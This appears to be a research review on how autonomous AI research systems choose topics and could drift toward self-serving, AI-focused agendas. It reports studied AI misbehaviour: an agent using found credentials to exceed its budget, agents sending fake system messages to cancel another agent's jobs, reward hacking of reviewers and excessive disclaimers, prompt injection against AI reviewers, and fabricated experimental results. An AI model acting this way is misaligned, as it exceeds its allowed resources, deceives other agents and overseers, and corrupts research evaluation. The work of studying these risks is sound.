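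Faster analysis can also put a weapon ahead of its defence without anyone intending it. Suppose that designing a virus takes five years of analysis, while a vaccine takes three years of analysis and a two-year trial. If both projects start today, they finish together. If AI makes analysis ten times as fast, the virus is ready in six months, but the vaccine still takes 2.3 years, which leaves the world unprotected for almost two years. To prevent this, someone would have to start the vaccine project earlier or delay the virus project.

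Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) makes the more hopeful point that, when progress is fast, speeding up a protective technology by even a few months could put it ahead of the danger. Early changes also affect later ones by altering who has power and what tools people have, according to Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?*

### What AI is likely to speed up first

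If nobody chooses the order, AI will probably speed up the research that gives it the clearest feedback. In AI research, that favors work on making models more capable over work on making them safe. A developer who changes a training method can soon see whether the model's scores improve. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) explains that safety researchers have to show what a system cannot be made to do, and to limit the worst outcome instead of improving the average one.

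Showing that something doesn't happen takes a lot of testing. If a model passes 1,000 independent tests, its failure rate could still be as high as 0.3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Lowering that limit to one in a million would take about three million tests without a failure, and the tests would have to resemble the situations the model will face.

Parts of safety research have clear measures, and AI has already done well on some of them. The automated researchers that beat 28 experienced people worked on ten known faults that benchmarks or automated audits could detect. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) cautions that their success may not carry over to open-ended research that is hard to supervise.

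*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes a step-by-step plan in which each generation of AI agents helps people work out whether the next one is scheming, meaning it secretly pursues its own goals while appearing to cooperate. The plan requires that the first generation isn't scheming, and it is more likely to work if each generation is only slightly more capable than the last. If capability research speeds up first, the jumps between generations could become too large for safety work to keep up.

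It is still uncertain whether AI will speed up safety research or capability research first. The need for enormous training runs could hold back some capability research, or AI could speed up both at nearly the same time. A developer can also influence the order, for example by letting safety researchers use a new model for a month before anyone uses it to build the next one.

### Building the tools first

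Some discoveries are valuable mainly because they speed up later work. Suppose that a research programme has T years left, that a tool takes s years to build, and that the tool makes all later work k times as fast. Building the tool first pays if

k × (T − s) > T

If a research programme has ten years left, building a tool that takes two years and makes later work 1.5 times as fast raises its output from 10 years' worth of results to 12. A second tool of the same kind raises it to 13.5. A third leaves it at 13.5, and a fourth lowers it to 10.1. So the programme should build two tools and spend the last six years on research that helps people directly.

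With 20 years left, the same calculation favors spending 14 years building seven tools. Without a deadline, it always favors building one more tool, so nobody ever benefits. An autonomous research system that reasons this way therefore needs a deadline for producing benefits, particularly since "tools first" could also be an excuse to expand AI.

The calculation also gives a benefit in year ten the same weight as one in year one. But a patient who dies in year three gets nothing from a tool that arrives in year four. Postponing direct benefits is easier to justify when the people who would have received them will still be alive later.

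A tool helps little unless it speeds up the slowest step. Suppose a drug study takes five years, including four years of following patients. A tool that doubles the speed of everything else saves six months, so the speedup, k, is only 1.11. If ten years remain and building the tool takes two of them, total output falls from ten years' worth of results at the original pace to 8.9.

Sometimes research should wait for a tool that somebody else is building. Suppose that finding a new drug candidate takes four years today but will take six months with software due in two years. Waiting would produce the candidate 18 months sooner. MacAskill and Moorhouse use a similar example, but warn against waiting if the danger the work addresses will arrive before the tool does, or if the work involves delays that AI can't shorten much, such as negotiating a treaty. A five-year trial of an existing drug should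 also start now, because AI can't shorten it much.

General research tools also speed up dangerous work. In 2002 Bostrom suggested developing superintelligence before advanced nanotechnology, because superintelligence would shorten the wait for defences. Nielsen replies that superintelligence would make things worse if it helped attackers more than defenders. By this reasoning, a sensor that detects unfamiliar viruses should come before a program that can design viruses for any purpose.

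### Can anyone tell which discoveries are dangerous?

The principle requires some idea of what a discovery will lead to. Months before the first atomic bomb exploded, Polanyi and Russell could not name a use for relativity. Even when people know what a technology does, they may disagree about whether it is defensive. Nielsen gives the example of a missile shield, which sounds protective but could make its owner more willing to strike first. A country could use vaccines offensively by protecting its own people before releasing a disease. Nielsen has also heard some well-informed people call brain-computer interfaces "obviously" defensive and others call them "obviously" offensive.

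Nielsen doubts that the principle works well for the long-run effects of new technologies, but thinks it is often clear whether an existing one, such as fire-resistant building materials, reduces risk. Sandbrink and colleagues conclude that people can sometimes foresee a technology's effects and change when it is developed. An autonomous research system should therefore rely on the principle mainly for work close to an application. It can tell a method for making a virus spread faster from a method for detecting one, but it has no good way to rank branches of number theory by danger.

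Those two methods may still depend on the same experiments. In 1955 the mathematician John von Neumann wrote that useful and harmful techniques "lie everywhere so close together" that nobody could separate them for long. He thought secrecy might last five years. Clancy points out that a few years could now be very valuable if advanced AI is likely to bring better defences within that time.

Nielsen recommends regularly reassessing each line of work and getting independent opinions from varied sources. Opinions from copies of one model would not be independent.

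### The cost of delay, and rivals who don't wait

Delaying research also shortens lives. Clancy's estimates imply that a year of science eventually adds about ten weeks to the average person's life, which is a strong reason not to slow all research because of one danger.

Delaying a single project does less harm, but the harm can still be large. The parasitic infection in the earlier example causes the loss of two million years of healthy life annually, so postponing a cure by a year could mean losing that many. Suppose the same research would also reveal how to make a weapon, and an attack with it would cause the loss of two billion healthy years. A year's delay is then worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of such an attack by more than 0.1 percentage points. If researchers could publish the cure without the dangerous details, they might avoid most of the harm from both the delay and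 an attack.

A system can delay a discovery only until somebody else makes it. If a rival will make it in three months, holding back gains three months at most, and the rival may be less careful. Suppose ten groups could each release a dangerous result, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. If their mistakes are independent, there is about a 65% chance that at least one group releases it. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that competition can favor countries that take shortcuts on safety and push others to do the same.

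This is a good argument against relying on restraint alone, but it doesn't apply to building defences. Forethought notes that one group can often speed up a protective technology by itself, whereas delaying a harmful one may require many groups to agree. Nielsen thinks Bostrom was too dismissive of bans, which can help even if they are imperfect. Delay is most practical when one supplier controls something scarce, which isn't the case for software that anyone can copy. For example, the Dutch company ASML has a near-monopoly on the machines that print the most advanced chips, and in 2018 the United States pressed it to restrict sales to China.

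### Priorities that hold across views of value

People who disagree about the purpose of research can still agree on some early priorities. A pandemic that kills researchers and closes laboratories would hurt both someone who wants cures and someone who wants theorems. To prepare for one, MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest installing ultraviolet lights that protect people indoors, stockpiling protective equipment, and tracking new pathogens.

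Market and need-based signals undervalue research that protects against future threats. A virus that doesn't exist yet has made nobody ill, so its measured disease burden is zero. Buyers also have little reason to pay for protection that mostly benefits other people. But this research would still matter if material needs faded. Clancy describes economic models by Charles Jones and Leopold Aschenbrenner in which societies put more effort into safety as they get richer, because extra spending improves people's lives less and less while survival remains just as important.

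Keeping choices reversible is another priority on many views of value. Suppose an irreversible project would bring a benefit of 10 units on one view and a loss of 10 on another, and each view has a 50% chance of being right. Going ahead now has an expected value of zero. If waiting loses 1 unit of value but reveals which view is right, the expected value rises to 4, because the project would go ahead only if the favorable view is right. This is a simple case of the value of information. MacAskill and Moorhouse propose a similar delay in settling other star systems, at least until people have had time to think about how to govern settlement.

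But waiting can also cause irreversible losses. When a species dies out, most of the evidence about its biology disappears, and when a glacier melts, so does its record of past climates. A system designed to preserve future options should study such things early, even if the knowledge has no known use yet. Proving a theorem can usually wait, since its subject won't disappear.

Tools that improve decisions, such as better forecasting and fact-checking, could help with many dangers, including ones that nobody has foreseen. Tools for coordination are riskier. Forethought warns that some could help a small group seize power, or commit people to choices before they are wise enough to make them. Bostrom listed surveillance in 2002 among the technologies that could reduce risk, whereas Nielsen expects it to increase risk unless people design it very carefully. Unlike cleaner indoor air, which protects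 everyone in the room, a surveillance network protects people only as far as its operators want it to.

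## What do AI systems study when they choose for themselves?

If an autonomous research system writes its own list of research questions, what it tends to include could matter as much as the rule for ranking them, because the rule can only rank questions on the list. In 2025 and 2026, several researchers let AI systems choose their own subjects with few or no constraints. Some systems mostly chose AI, while others hardly mentioned it. Small changes in the instructions often came with large changes in subject.

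### Thirteen runs with changing instructions

*Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (Fujimura, 2026) describes AI agents that carry out whole studies, from writing the question to revising the paper. A person sets the research area in a sentence or two, and the agent lists candidate questions and chooses one. Fujimura developed the system over 13 runs, changing the instructions between them, and published counts for every run. The candidates not shown in the table concerned computer systems or mathematics.

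| Run | Model | What the instructions said about the area | Candidates | On AI behavior or research practice | On tools for AI agents | On societal problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-6-Sol | Nothing | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | GPT-6.1-Sol | Computer science | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | Claude Opus 5.5 | Computer science | 10 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 4 | Claude Opus 5.5 | Computer science, "AI-era problems" welcome | 16 | 9 | 4 | 2 |
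| 5 | GPT-6 | Same as run 4 | 11 | 2 | 8 | 0 |
| 6 | Claude Opus 5.5 | Computer science, for future AI research agents to read | 19 | 16 | 2 | 0 |
| 7 | Claude Opus 5.5 | Same as run 6 | 18 | 15 | 0 | 1 |
| 8 | GPT-6.1-Sol | Same as run 6 | 15 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 9 | GPT-6.1-Sol | Computer science, for people in the field to read | 15 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | GPT-6.1-Sol | Same as run 9 | 15 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
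| 11 | GPT-6.1-Sol | No field, but a hint to work on societal problems | 15 | 0 | 0 | 14 |
| 12 | GPT-6.1-Sol | Same hint, starting from recent technologies | 17 | 2 | 0 | 15 |
| 13 | Claude Opus 5.5 | Same as run 12 | 15 | 0 | 0 | 15 |

In runs 6 and 7, the instructions named future AI research agents as the readers. Claude Opus 5.5 proposed mostly studies of AI behavior or research practice, which made up 16 of 19 candidates in run 6 and 15 of 18 in run 7. In run 6, it chose to study whether AI agents check a result less carefully when it supports their hypothesis. In run 7, it chose to run numerical checks on the benchmark scores in papers about language models. The named readers probably explain much of this focus, since a person asked to write for a particular audience would also propose topics related to that audience.

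The model seems to have mattered too. GPT-6.1-Sol had the same field and readers in run 8, but only 4 of its 15 candidates were on these subjects. Fujimura notes that the number fell to zero in run 9, when people in the field became the readers. But it rose to three in run 10, with the same readers as run 9, so the change of readers may have made little difference to this model.

Seven of the 15 candidates in run 10 concerned compression, storage, caching (keeping data at hand for reuse) or removing duplicate data. The instructions had put limits of this kind on the run itself, so the agent apparently derived research topics from its own working conditions. It ended up studying how much work a cache can save. Seven of run 10's candidates also matched candidates from run 9, although neither run had access to the other.

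Before run 11, Fujimura removed the restriction to computer science and added a sentence inviting research that discovers societal problems, or helps solve them, using open data. In that run, which used the same model as runs 9 and 10, 14 of the 15 candidates concerned such problems. The agent chose to study how water authorities monitor PFAS, a group of long-lasting industrial chemicals, in drinking water. The added sentence may not fully explain the change, because the new instructions also told the agent not to take topics from the run's resource limits and described the intended readers as people who work on the problem.

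These comparisons are not controlled, because the model, its software and other parts of the instructions changed along with the research area. Most settings also had only one or two runs. Fujimura classified the candidates without an independent check, and Claude Opus 5.5, one of the models under study, drafted the paper from the project's records. Fujimura never tried removing the field without adding the hint, so the run closest to a free choice is run 1, where the agent had no field and no procedure for choosing. It listed two mathematical questions, picked a variant of the birthday problem (how likely it is that two people in a group share a birthday), and finished in about 12 minutes, though it had three hours.

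Fujimura then fixed the instructions, keeping the hint, and ran the system five more times. The 77 new candidates covered nine fields, from health to cultural heritage, and none was about AI or research practice. But the same resources recurred. AlphaEarth, a collection of satellite data, appeared on the list of technologies in all five runs and in four of the five studies the agents chose. The instructions required a recent technology with public outputs, and public data for checking the answers, which few resources offer.

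### The streetlight effect

The streetlight effect is the tendency to study what is easy to investigate instead of what matters. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) tried to measure and reduce this effect in Station, an environment where several AI agents choose their own research directions, run experiments and read one another's papers.

Du and Chung gave Station's agents the main questions from three recent conference papers on AI, without the findings, and turned off web access. The six agents, running on three different models, worked for 300 rounds. Du and Chung had divided each paper's findings into 10 to 12 parts, and they counted how many of these the agents' final reports recovered. Station recovered 62.7% on average. A rival system, Codex Multiagent-v2, recovered 15.4% with the same total time for experiments. Another, AI Scientist-v2,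 recovered between 14.4% and 20.6%, depending on the model it used.

Station did best (75.8%) on studying whether a game-playing AI forms internal plans and worst (41.9%) on studying how a type of neural network remembers and forgets. In the second task, the agents had to train the networks themselves, so they had more to decide. They often worked on improving the networks' memory, where every attempt produced a score. They rarely explained how the networks abruptly discard old information, which was part of the original paper's findings.

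Du and Chung added two mechanisms to counter this. In the first, a supervising agent requires each of the others to submit a proposal and stick to it for a set number of rounds, allowing a change of direction only in exceptional cases, such as missing software. The second interrupts each agent every 50 rounds and prompts it to reassess its work, often from the viewpoint of a human researcher in the field. One agent had been studying how the game-playing AI keeps track of walls, which never move. After a reassessment, it applied the same method to the boxes the AI pushes, which have much more to do with planning.

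Without the two mechanisms, recovery on the planning task fell from 75.8% to 57.9%, and the average project lasted 55.5 rounds instead of 67.0. The largest losses were findings that depended on earlier ones, such as using a representation of the AI's plan to change what it does. Du and Chung removed both mechanisms together, in three runs on one task, so they can't say which one helped. Rival systems recovered between 6% and 19% on this task, so most of Station's advantage must come from something other than the two mechanisms, perhaps from having several models that each pursue their own ideas.

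Recovering a published finding is also a limited test of judgment, because someone else has already asked the main question and decided which answers count. Du and Chung asked one of the planning paper's authors to rate 24 agent proposals that didn't overlap with the paper's findings. The author scored 75% of them 1 or 2 out of 5, saying they focused on details that would reveal little about the main question. This is one person's opinion, and authors may well prefer their own questions, but it suggests that persistence alone doesn't lead agents to important problems.

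Other researchers describe similar tendencies. *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift* (2026), about research on four-legged robots, reports that automated research loops tend to keep making small refinements to their current best design unless something outside the loop directs them. Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, argue that AI favors problems with plenty of data and a number to optimise. In their example, a system can readily search for solid battery materials with higher conductivity, but a useful battery must also be safe to make and possible to recycle, and a person has to decide which of these requirements is limiting the field.

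Not every system narrows its range of topics. *AI Scientist Mission Control (AIMC)* (2026) reports that FARS, which writes research papers by itself, kept returning to its main topics while spending a steady share of its effort on less common ones. This is evidence that its topics varied, but it doesn't show that they were important.

### Conversations, social networks and advice

Some evidence comes from agents that were not doing research in the usual sense. Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, told agents running on six models that they had no task and could do what they wanted. Each model had three runs of ten rounds. In 11 of the 18 runs the agent mainly studied itself, experimenting on its own thinking in four and philosophising about its own nature in seven. In the other seven it built a project, such as a route-finding algorithm inspired by ants.

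What the agents chose depended heavily on the model. GPT-5 and o3 started projects in all six of their runs, while Claude Opus 4.1 wrote about its own nature in all three of its runs. But the instructions told each agent that it existed "in cycles" and had a lasting memory, which encourages reflection on both. The agents couldn't run code and could only store notes and write to the person running the experiment, so they had little else to investigate. None of them asked for more capabilities.

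Tagliabue and Dung (2025), in *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, asked three Claude models what they wanted to talk about, 100 times for each of three wordings, and counted the keywords. When asked what it would "most like" to talk about if it could select anything, Claude Opus 4 mentioned "consciousness" 74 times. When they invited it to talk about anything it liked, the most common keywords were "liminal" (31 times) and "spaces" (29), and "consciousness" was not in the top ten. For Claude Sonnet 3.7, "AI" was the most common keyword under the first wording, with 78 mentions, but was not in the top ten under the second.

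The weakest evidence comes from Moltbook, a social network where AI agents post and people are supposed only to watch. *How do AI agents talk about science and research?* (Wieczorek, 2026) covers 357 posts and 2,526 replies found by searching for words such as "science", "experiment" and "theory". The largest group of texts, 1,208, dealt with identity and consciousness, and another 692 dealt with how AI agents work. Only 144 dealt with science, technology, engineering or mathematics, though posts on these subjects attracted extra comments, at least as many as posts about identity.

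It's doubtful that the agents chose these subjects. *When Agents Talk* (2026) explains that owners write files that set what their agents believe and which topics they take up. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) found that the consciousness claims that made the site famous came overwhelmingly from agents with strong signs of direct human prompting. A few accounts can also distort a count. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026) found one that posted 6,384 times in 15 days. That study also had no comparable sample of people discussing AI. However, *Form Without Function* (2026) reports that some traits, including the agents' similar identities and vocabulary, stayed the same when the site's instructions changed, and attributes those traits to the models.

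Models also seem to overvalue AI when people ask them for advice. In *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026) asked 11 models for their top five choices in investment, study, careers and new businesses. AI appeared in 75% of the lists and usually came first when it did. Nobody knows what the right percentage would be, and the questions included phrases like "right now", which make models recommend AI more often.

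Their salary test has a better standard of comparison. The researchers paired similar American job records, one with an AI-related title and one without, then swapped only the titles. An AI title raised the models' salary estimates by 10%, although the real AI jobs paid only about 3% more than the matched ones. All 11 models overestimated pay more for AI jobs than for similar non-AI jobs.

The error seen with salaries could also affect a research ranking. Suppose a study of soil is worth 105 units and a study of AI is worth 100. A system that overestimated only the AI study by 10% would score it at 110 and choose it. An error of that size wouldn't change the choice when one project was worth several times as much as the other, but it could tip many close decisions toward AI.

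### Five explanations for an interest in AI

The wording of instructions is the best-supported explanation for what AI systems choose to study. As its instructions changed, Claude Opus 5.5 went from 3 of 10 candidate topics about AI behavior or research practice to 16 of 19, and later to none of 15. Changing a few words also changed Claude Opus 4's favorite subjects. But wording can't explain why GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 behaved differently under nearly the same instructions when writing for AI readers.

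Training is the natural explanation for such differences. Models learn from a great deal of recent writing that treats AI as the most promising subject, and companies then train them to answer as AI assistants. Szeider thinks training on human text is the most plausible cause of his agents' behavior. The salary results also fit this explanation, since models from many companies made the same kind of error and probably learned from much of the same text. But none of these studies changed a model's training, so the evidence is circumstantial. They also can't separate the effect of the original text from that of the later training, which differs more between companies.

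AI may also be popular because an agent with a computer can easily study it. The agent can question a language model a thousand times and have the answers scored within the hour, whereas an attempt to make a new battery material can take months, as Bisht and colleagues point out. If this were the main reason, agents should choose computer systems and mathematics just as often. This was true of GPT-6.1-Sol, with 38 of its 45 candidates in runs 8 to 10 on those two subjects and only 7 on AI or research practice. Ease of checking explains much less about Claude Opus 4.1, which wrote about its own nature when it could not test anything it wrote.

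Working conditions probably explain the storage questions in run 10, and perhaps some of the self-study among Szeider's agents, which had little to work with except their own memories. Wieczorek likewise connects the discussions on Moltbook with the memory and self-reflection built into such agents. This explanation covers narrower topics than the others, since a shortage of storage gives an agent a reason to study caches but hardly a reason to study consciousness.

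The last possibility is that some models prefer AI as a subject. A preference here means a steady tendency to choose one subject over others of equal merit, even when that means giving something up. It doesn't require feelings. Tagliabue and Dung tested for something like this with a simulated building in which one room held messages on a model's favorite topics. In some sessions, that room cost the most to enter. The models' choices often matched their stated preferences, but more closely in some models and conditions than in others. Tagliabue and Dung add that a choice might only reflect a habit of pleasing people or the developer's safeguards.

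This evidence suggests that wording and training together explain most of what researchers have seen, and that agents given a technical field choose work they can do on a computer because the results are easier to check. There is little reason yet to think that current models pursue AI research for its own sake, or for their own benefit. Developers still have reason to worry if the simpler explanations are right, because a system that studied AI out of habit would neglect the parasitic infection just as much as one that preferred AI.

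### How to tell them apart

An experiment could change one suspected cause at a time and count how many candidate questions concern AI.

| Explanation | What to change | Expected result if it is right |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | The field and readers that the instructions name | The same model's share of AI questions rises and falls with the words |
| Working conditions | The limits and tools that the agent has | Topics follow the limits, for example from storage to electricity |
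| Ease of checking | Ready data and fast tests for subjects other than AI | AI loses its lead over those subjects |
| Training | Extra training for copies of one model, on papers about AI or about biology | The copies choose different subjects under the same instructions |
| Preference | A higher price, in computing time, for questions about AI | The model keeps choosing them |

The first three changes are practical to test in every combination. Four models, three wordings and two sets of limits, each with or without ready data, make 48 combinations, or 960 runs at 20 runs each. Fujimura's agents took 33 to 72 minutes to settle on a topic, and each run could stop at that point. One wording should name no field, readers or kind of problem, a case Fujimura left out. The analysis should compare whole runs rather than individual questions, because the 15 or so questions in one list influence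 one another.

The people who sort the questions should not know which run each one came from. Human researchers should also write questions under the same instructions, because a large share of questions about AI is odd only if people would have written fewer. They might write at least as many, since the instructions name AI agents as the readers.

The training test is harder. Most companies don't let outsiders retrain their best models, so researchers would have to use an open model. Adding a few thousand papers may have little effect compared with its existing training data. The result could also overlap with the test for preference, since preferences may come from training.

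A willingness to pay more for AI questions would also be ambiguous, because the model might be overestimating what the answers are worth, as the models did with salaries. To test this, the experimenter could offer pairs of questions that experts had rated equally valuable, tell the model so, and ask for its own estimates before it chose. If the model rated the two questions equally and still paid more for the one about AI, overestimating the answer's worth would not explain the choice.

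## How could AI-run research come to serve itself, and what would prevent it?

A self-serving research agenda is a pattern of research choices that benefits the AI systems doing the research, or their growth, at the expense of the people the research is meant to serve. This definition rests on effects rather than motives because habit and preference can lead to the same neglect. A charity, for example, can spend more of its income on fundraising every year, and less on its cause, without anyone there wanting that.

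Research that benefits AI can also benefit people. A system that spends 40% of its budget on a better protein model may find a cure for the parasitic infection years sooner, but patients gain nothing if it keeps improving the model until the money runs out. Judging whether an agenda is self-serving therefore means comparing what people get from it with what they would have got from another agenda that cost the same. At least four processes could produce a self-serving agenda, and they could reinforce one another.

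### Chasing a measure too far

A system that can't observe the value of research has to rely on a proxy, such as citations or surprise. Suppose it can choose among 1,000 studies (the numbers are invented). For 990 of them, the predicted number of citations equals the study's worth, which is spread evenly from 0 to 100. The other ten are worth 10 each but would get 150 citations, perhaps because their subject is fashionable. The system compares a random sample of the studies and carries out the one with the most predicted citations.

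| Studies compared | Chance of including an overrated one | Average worth of the chosen study |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 50 |
| 10 | 10% | 83 |
| 200 | 89% | 20 |
| 1,000 | 100% | 10 |

Comparing ten studies is better than picking one blindly, but comparing 200 is worse. A more capable system can consider more ideas, so the same flaw in the measure would do it more harm.

Agents that learn from rewards do exploit such flaws. *CheatBench* (2026) reports that Anthropic undid part of a model's training after agents learned to write for reviewers whom their instructions never mentioned. The agents had also learned to earn a reward for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) warns about prompt injection, in which a submitted paper contains instructions meant to sway an AI reviewer. A research system rewarded for favorable reviews could learn to insert such instructions,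 or to write what reviewers like.

Overrated studies waste money whatever their subject, but they make an agenda self-serving only if they tend to expand AI. Models' estimates do seem to err in that direction. Besides salaries, Trabelsi and colleagues had the same models estimate how many degrees and other credentials university programs awarded. Relative to the true numbers, the estimates for AI programs were about 28% higher than those for similar computing programs. The gap was about 15% for programs where the models could see a record from the previous year. These errors are about universities, though. Researchers have observed agents gaming measures and models overrating AI, but not a research agenda drifting toward AI as a result.

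### Compute helps with almost any goal

Instrumental convergence is the idea that some intermediate goals are useful for such a wide range of final goals that many different agents are likely to pursue them. For example, more computing power would help both a system trying to cure a parasitic infection and one trying to prove theorems about primes. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, names Stephen Omohundro and Nick Bostrom as the idea's main advocates. Their examples of such goals include acquiring resources, gaining information and becoming more intelligent, and a research system might achieve all three through AI research.

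The earlier "tools first" calculation is a simple case, and a system could follow it without any wish for power or survival.

Tarsney examines the idea formally using an agent with random goals. In a simplified version, one option lets the agent choose later between two outcomes, and the other leads to a third. If every ranking of the outcomes is equally likely, the agent has a two-thirds chance of preferring the option that keeps two outcomes open. But if one option leads to a choice between A and B and the other to a choice between C and D, nobody can predict the agent's preference without knowing its goals. Tarsney proves that no convergent goal can rank every set of options, and concludes that the idea is partly true but may not predict much, except for agents with a good chance of near-absolute power. A research system choosing between a data centre and a telescope seems closer to the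 case with four outcomes, because each would allow research that the other would not.

An agent may not pursue something even when it would be useful. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that money would help with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. Likewise, a research system that gave enough weight to patients might stop at one data centre. Thorstad mainly argues against the much stronger claim that AI systems would seek enough power to disempower humanity permanently. A research agenda could become self-serving in a far less extreme way, for example if another 2% of its budget moved to AI every year, and his criticism doesn't settle whether that would happen.

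In experiments, AI agents have exceeded their resource limits, though on a small scale. *RSIGym* (2026) describes an environment in which agents try to improve AI systems on a fixed budget. One agent, running on Anthropic's Opus 5, found credentials for its own model, whose costs the researchers billed separately. It used them to send requests to about 14 models, checking whether each request changed its balance. It made 15 successful requests, worth about $0.06, before the researchers stopped the run.

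In *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), some agents sharing a computing cluster tried to get rid of another agent's jobs. They sent it fake system messages telling it to cancel its own work, in one case "to avoid account suspension". None of them tried to reconfigure the cluster itself.

An agent might do these things only to finish the task it was given, so neither experiment shows a desire to grow. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) notes that tests of power-seeking often use proxies, such as whether a model cheats at chess or overrides an instruction to shut down. Neither has much to do with choosing research topics. Philosophers have argued that AI systems might steer research toward AI to gain resources, but researchers have not observed this. In the autonomous runs described earlier, wording and training better explained an interest in AI.

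### AI research that pays for more AI research

An agenda could also shift toward AI because AI research earns more. Suppose a funder gives AI research and research on the parasite first-year budgets of 50 units each. After that, each programme's budget is whatever its results earned the year before. AI research earns 1.2 units per unit spent, while parasite research earns 0.9 because the patients are poor. After ten years, AI research has 310 units a year and parasite research has 17. AI's share has grown from 50% to 95% without anyone deciding that the infection mattered less.

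AI research may also speed itself up. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) describes a possible loop in which AI systems find software improvements that lead to more capable systems, which then find further improvements. It adds that a shortage of compute, or the difficulty of fitting AI into existing work, could slow the loop.

Part of this process already exists, since AI companies sell access to their models, spend money on AI research, and aim to automate that research. But people at the companies still make the main decisions, and customers can stop paying for products they don't want. Customers would have less influence if most income went to the owners of compute, as in gradual disempowerment scenarios.

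Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, argues that AI-run investment would send money to AI infrastructure and underfund the sectors that serve people. In Sahoo's simulations, human institutions lose the ability to recover control within 15 to 20 years. Giving people a way to contest decisions and reserving some attention for the most important problems only delays this loss to between 25 and 35 years. These figures come from equations that Sahoo chose, not from observations, so they are hardly a forecast. There is also no evidence yet of an AI system shifting its own choice of subjects toward AI because its AI research paid better.

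### Reviewers that like familiar writing

AI reviewers could favor AI-run projects by giving higher marks to work that resembles their own. AI already writes many peer reviews. *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* (2026) cites a detector that classified about 21% of the reviews at ICLR 2026, a leading machine-learning conference, as fully AI-generated.

Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2024), in *AI-AI Bias*, showed models two abstracts, one written by a person and the other by a model, and asked which paper belonged in a literature review. Eight models chose the abstracts written by GPT-4 between 52% and 82% of the time. Human assistants also chose them in 60% of comparisons, so the GPT-4 abstracts may have been better, and the researchers called this result inconclusive. The evidence of bias was clearer for advertisements, where people chose GPT-4's version only 28% of the time and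 seven of the eight models chose it more than 80%.

Models seem to prefer model-written text in general, and any extra preference for their own is small. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) reanalysed a later version of the experiment, in which five models each wrote descriptions and judged those of all five. On average, models chose their own abstracts over human ones 60.5% of the time and other models' abstracts 61.5% of the time. Across abstracts, products and films together, the extra preference for a model's own text was 1.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval −0.8 to 4.6). Żatuchin cites research suggesting that judges score text higher when they can easily predict its wording, whoever wrote it, which may explain the shared preference.

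*LLM-REVal* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025) found a larger effect in a simulated conference. An AI agent wrote 100 papers on the same topics as 100 real ones, and AI reviewers accepted 78% of the AI-written papers and 49% of the human ones. When people compared the 15 pairs with the largest gaps in score, they preferred the human paper 57% of the time and the AI paper 33% of the time. The AI-written papers also contained made-up results, because the agent predicted the outcomes of its experiments instead of running them.

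Style explains some of this. When a model polished 40% of the text in human papers without changing the content, their average score rose from 5.69 to 5.94, just short of the 6 needed for acceptance. Human papers whose abstracts used more negative words, often because they discussed risks, bias or limitations, also tended to score lower. This could put critical work at a disadvantage if AI reviewers judged research on the dangers of AI. But AI-written papers with more negative words scored higher, so the reviewers may have been reacting to a negative tone rather than the subject.

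Real conferences show much less favoritism. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (Sharma, Joachims and Dean, 2026) analysed more than 125,000 paper-review pairs from three conferences, using word patterns to detect AI assistance. At ICLR, AI-assisted reviews scored human papers 0.25 points higher than human reviews did, and AI-assisted papers 0.63 points higher. The 0.38-point gap may not be favoritism, because AI-assisted reviews are generally lenient toward weak papers, and AI-assisted papers are more often weak. When the researchers compared reviews of the same paper, the gap fell to about 0.10 points and was not statistically significant at any level of paper quality. Some quality levels included very few AI-assisted papers (only 29 among the best), so the analysis could have missed a modest preference.

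Leniency toward all papers could do as much damage as favoritism. When Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4o write complete reviews on its own, it rated nearly every paper between 6 and 7 out of 10, regardless of quality. In *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026), 47 of 50 reviews by a Llama model contained phrases such as "highly recommend" or "significant contribution", compared with 44 of 192 human reviews. *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* concludes that an AI referee can tell whether a finance paper is correct and clearly written, but not whether it matters. A research system that relied on such referees could spend its budget on papers that were correct and clear but unimportant.

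All of these experiments tested reactions to writing. Reviewers' preference for AI writing would help an AI-written paper about soil as much as one about AI. That preference could therefore shift money from human researchers to AI systems, but it wouldn't by itself shift research toward AI as a subject. The studies also measured scores and choices between texts, not what a research community went on to study.

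### Why the worry may be exaggerated

Investment in AI may serve people well. Whether profitable AI research shrinks other work or funds it depends on who receives the profits. In the budget example, parasite research shrank because each programme kept its own earnings. If the funder had pooled the earnings and split them equally every year, parasite research would have had 81 units after ten years instead of 17, because AI research would have subsidised it.

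Human scientists also favor their own fields. Weisskopf, who ran a particle physics laboratory, rated particle physics much more highly than Weinberg did. This is tolerable partly because physicists and biologists compete for the same money, so their biases partly cancel. Copies of one model would all have the same bias, and Żatuchin's results suggest that using different models wouldn't fully solve the problem. Still, the bias of human scientists is a reason not to expect perfect neutrality from AI systems.

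A system without lasting goals arguably has no interest to serve, and a language model that starts each run with no memory of the last one might be such a system. This is a good objection to the argument from instrumental convergence, which assumes an agent with goals. It matters much less for the other processes, because a budget rule or a reviewer's taste can favor the growth of AI across thousands of separate runs even if the systems in those runs have no goals.

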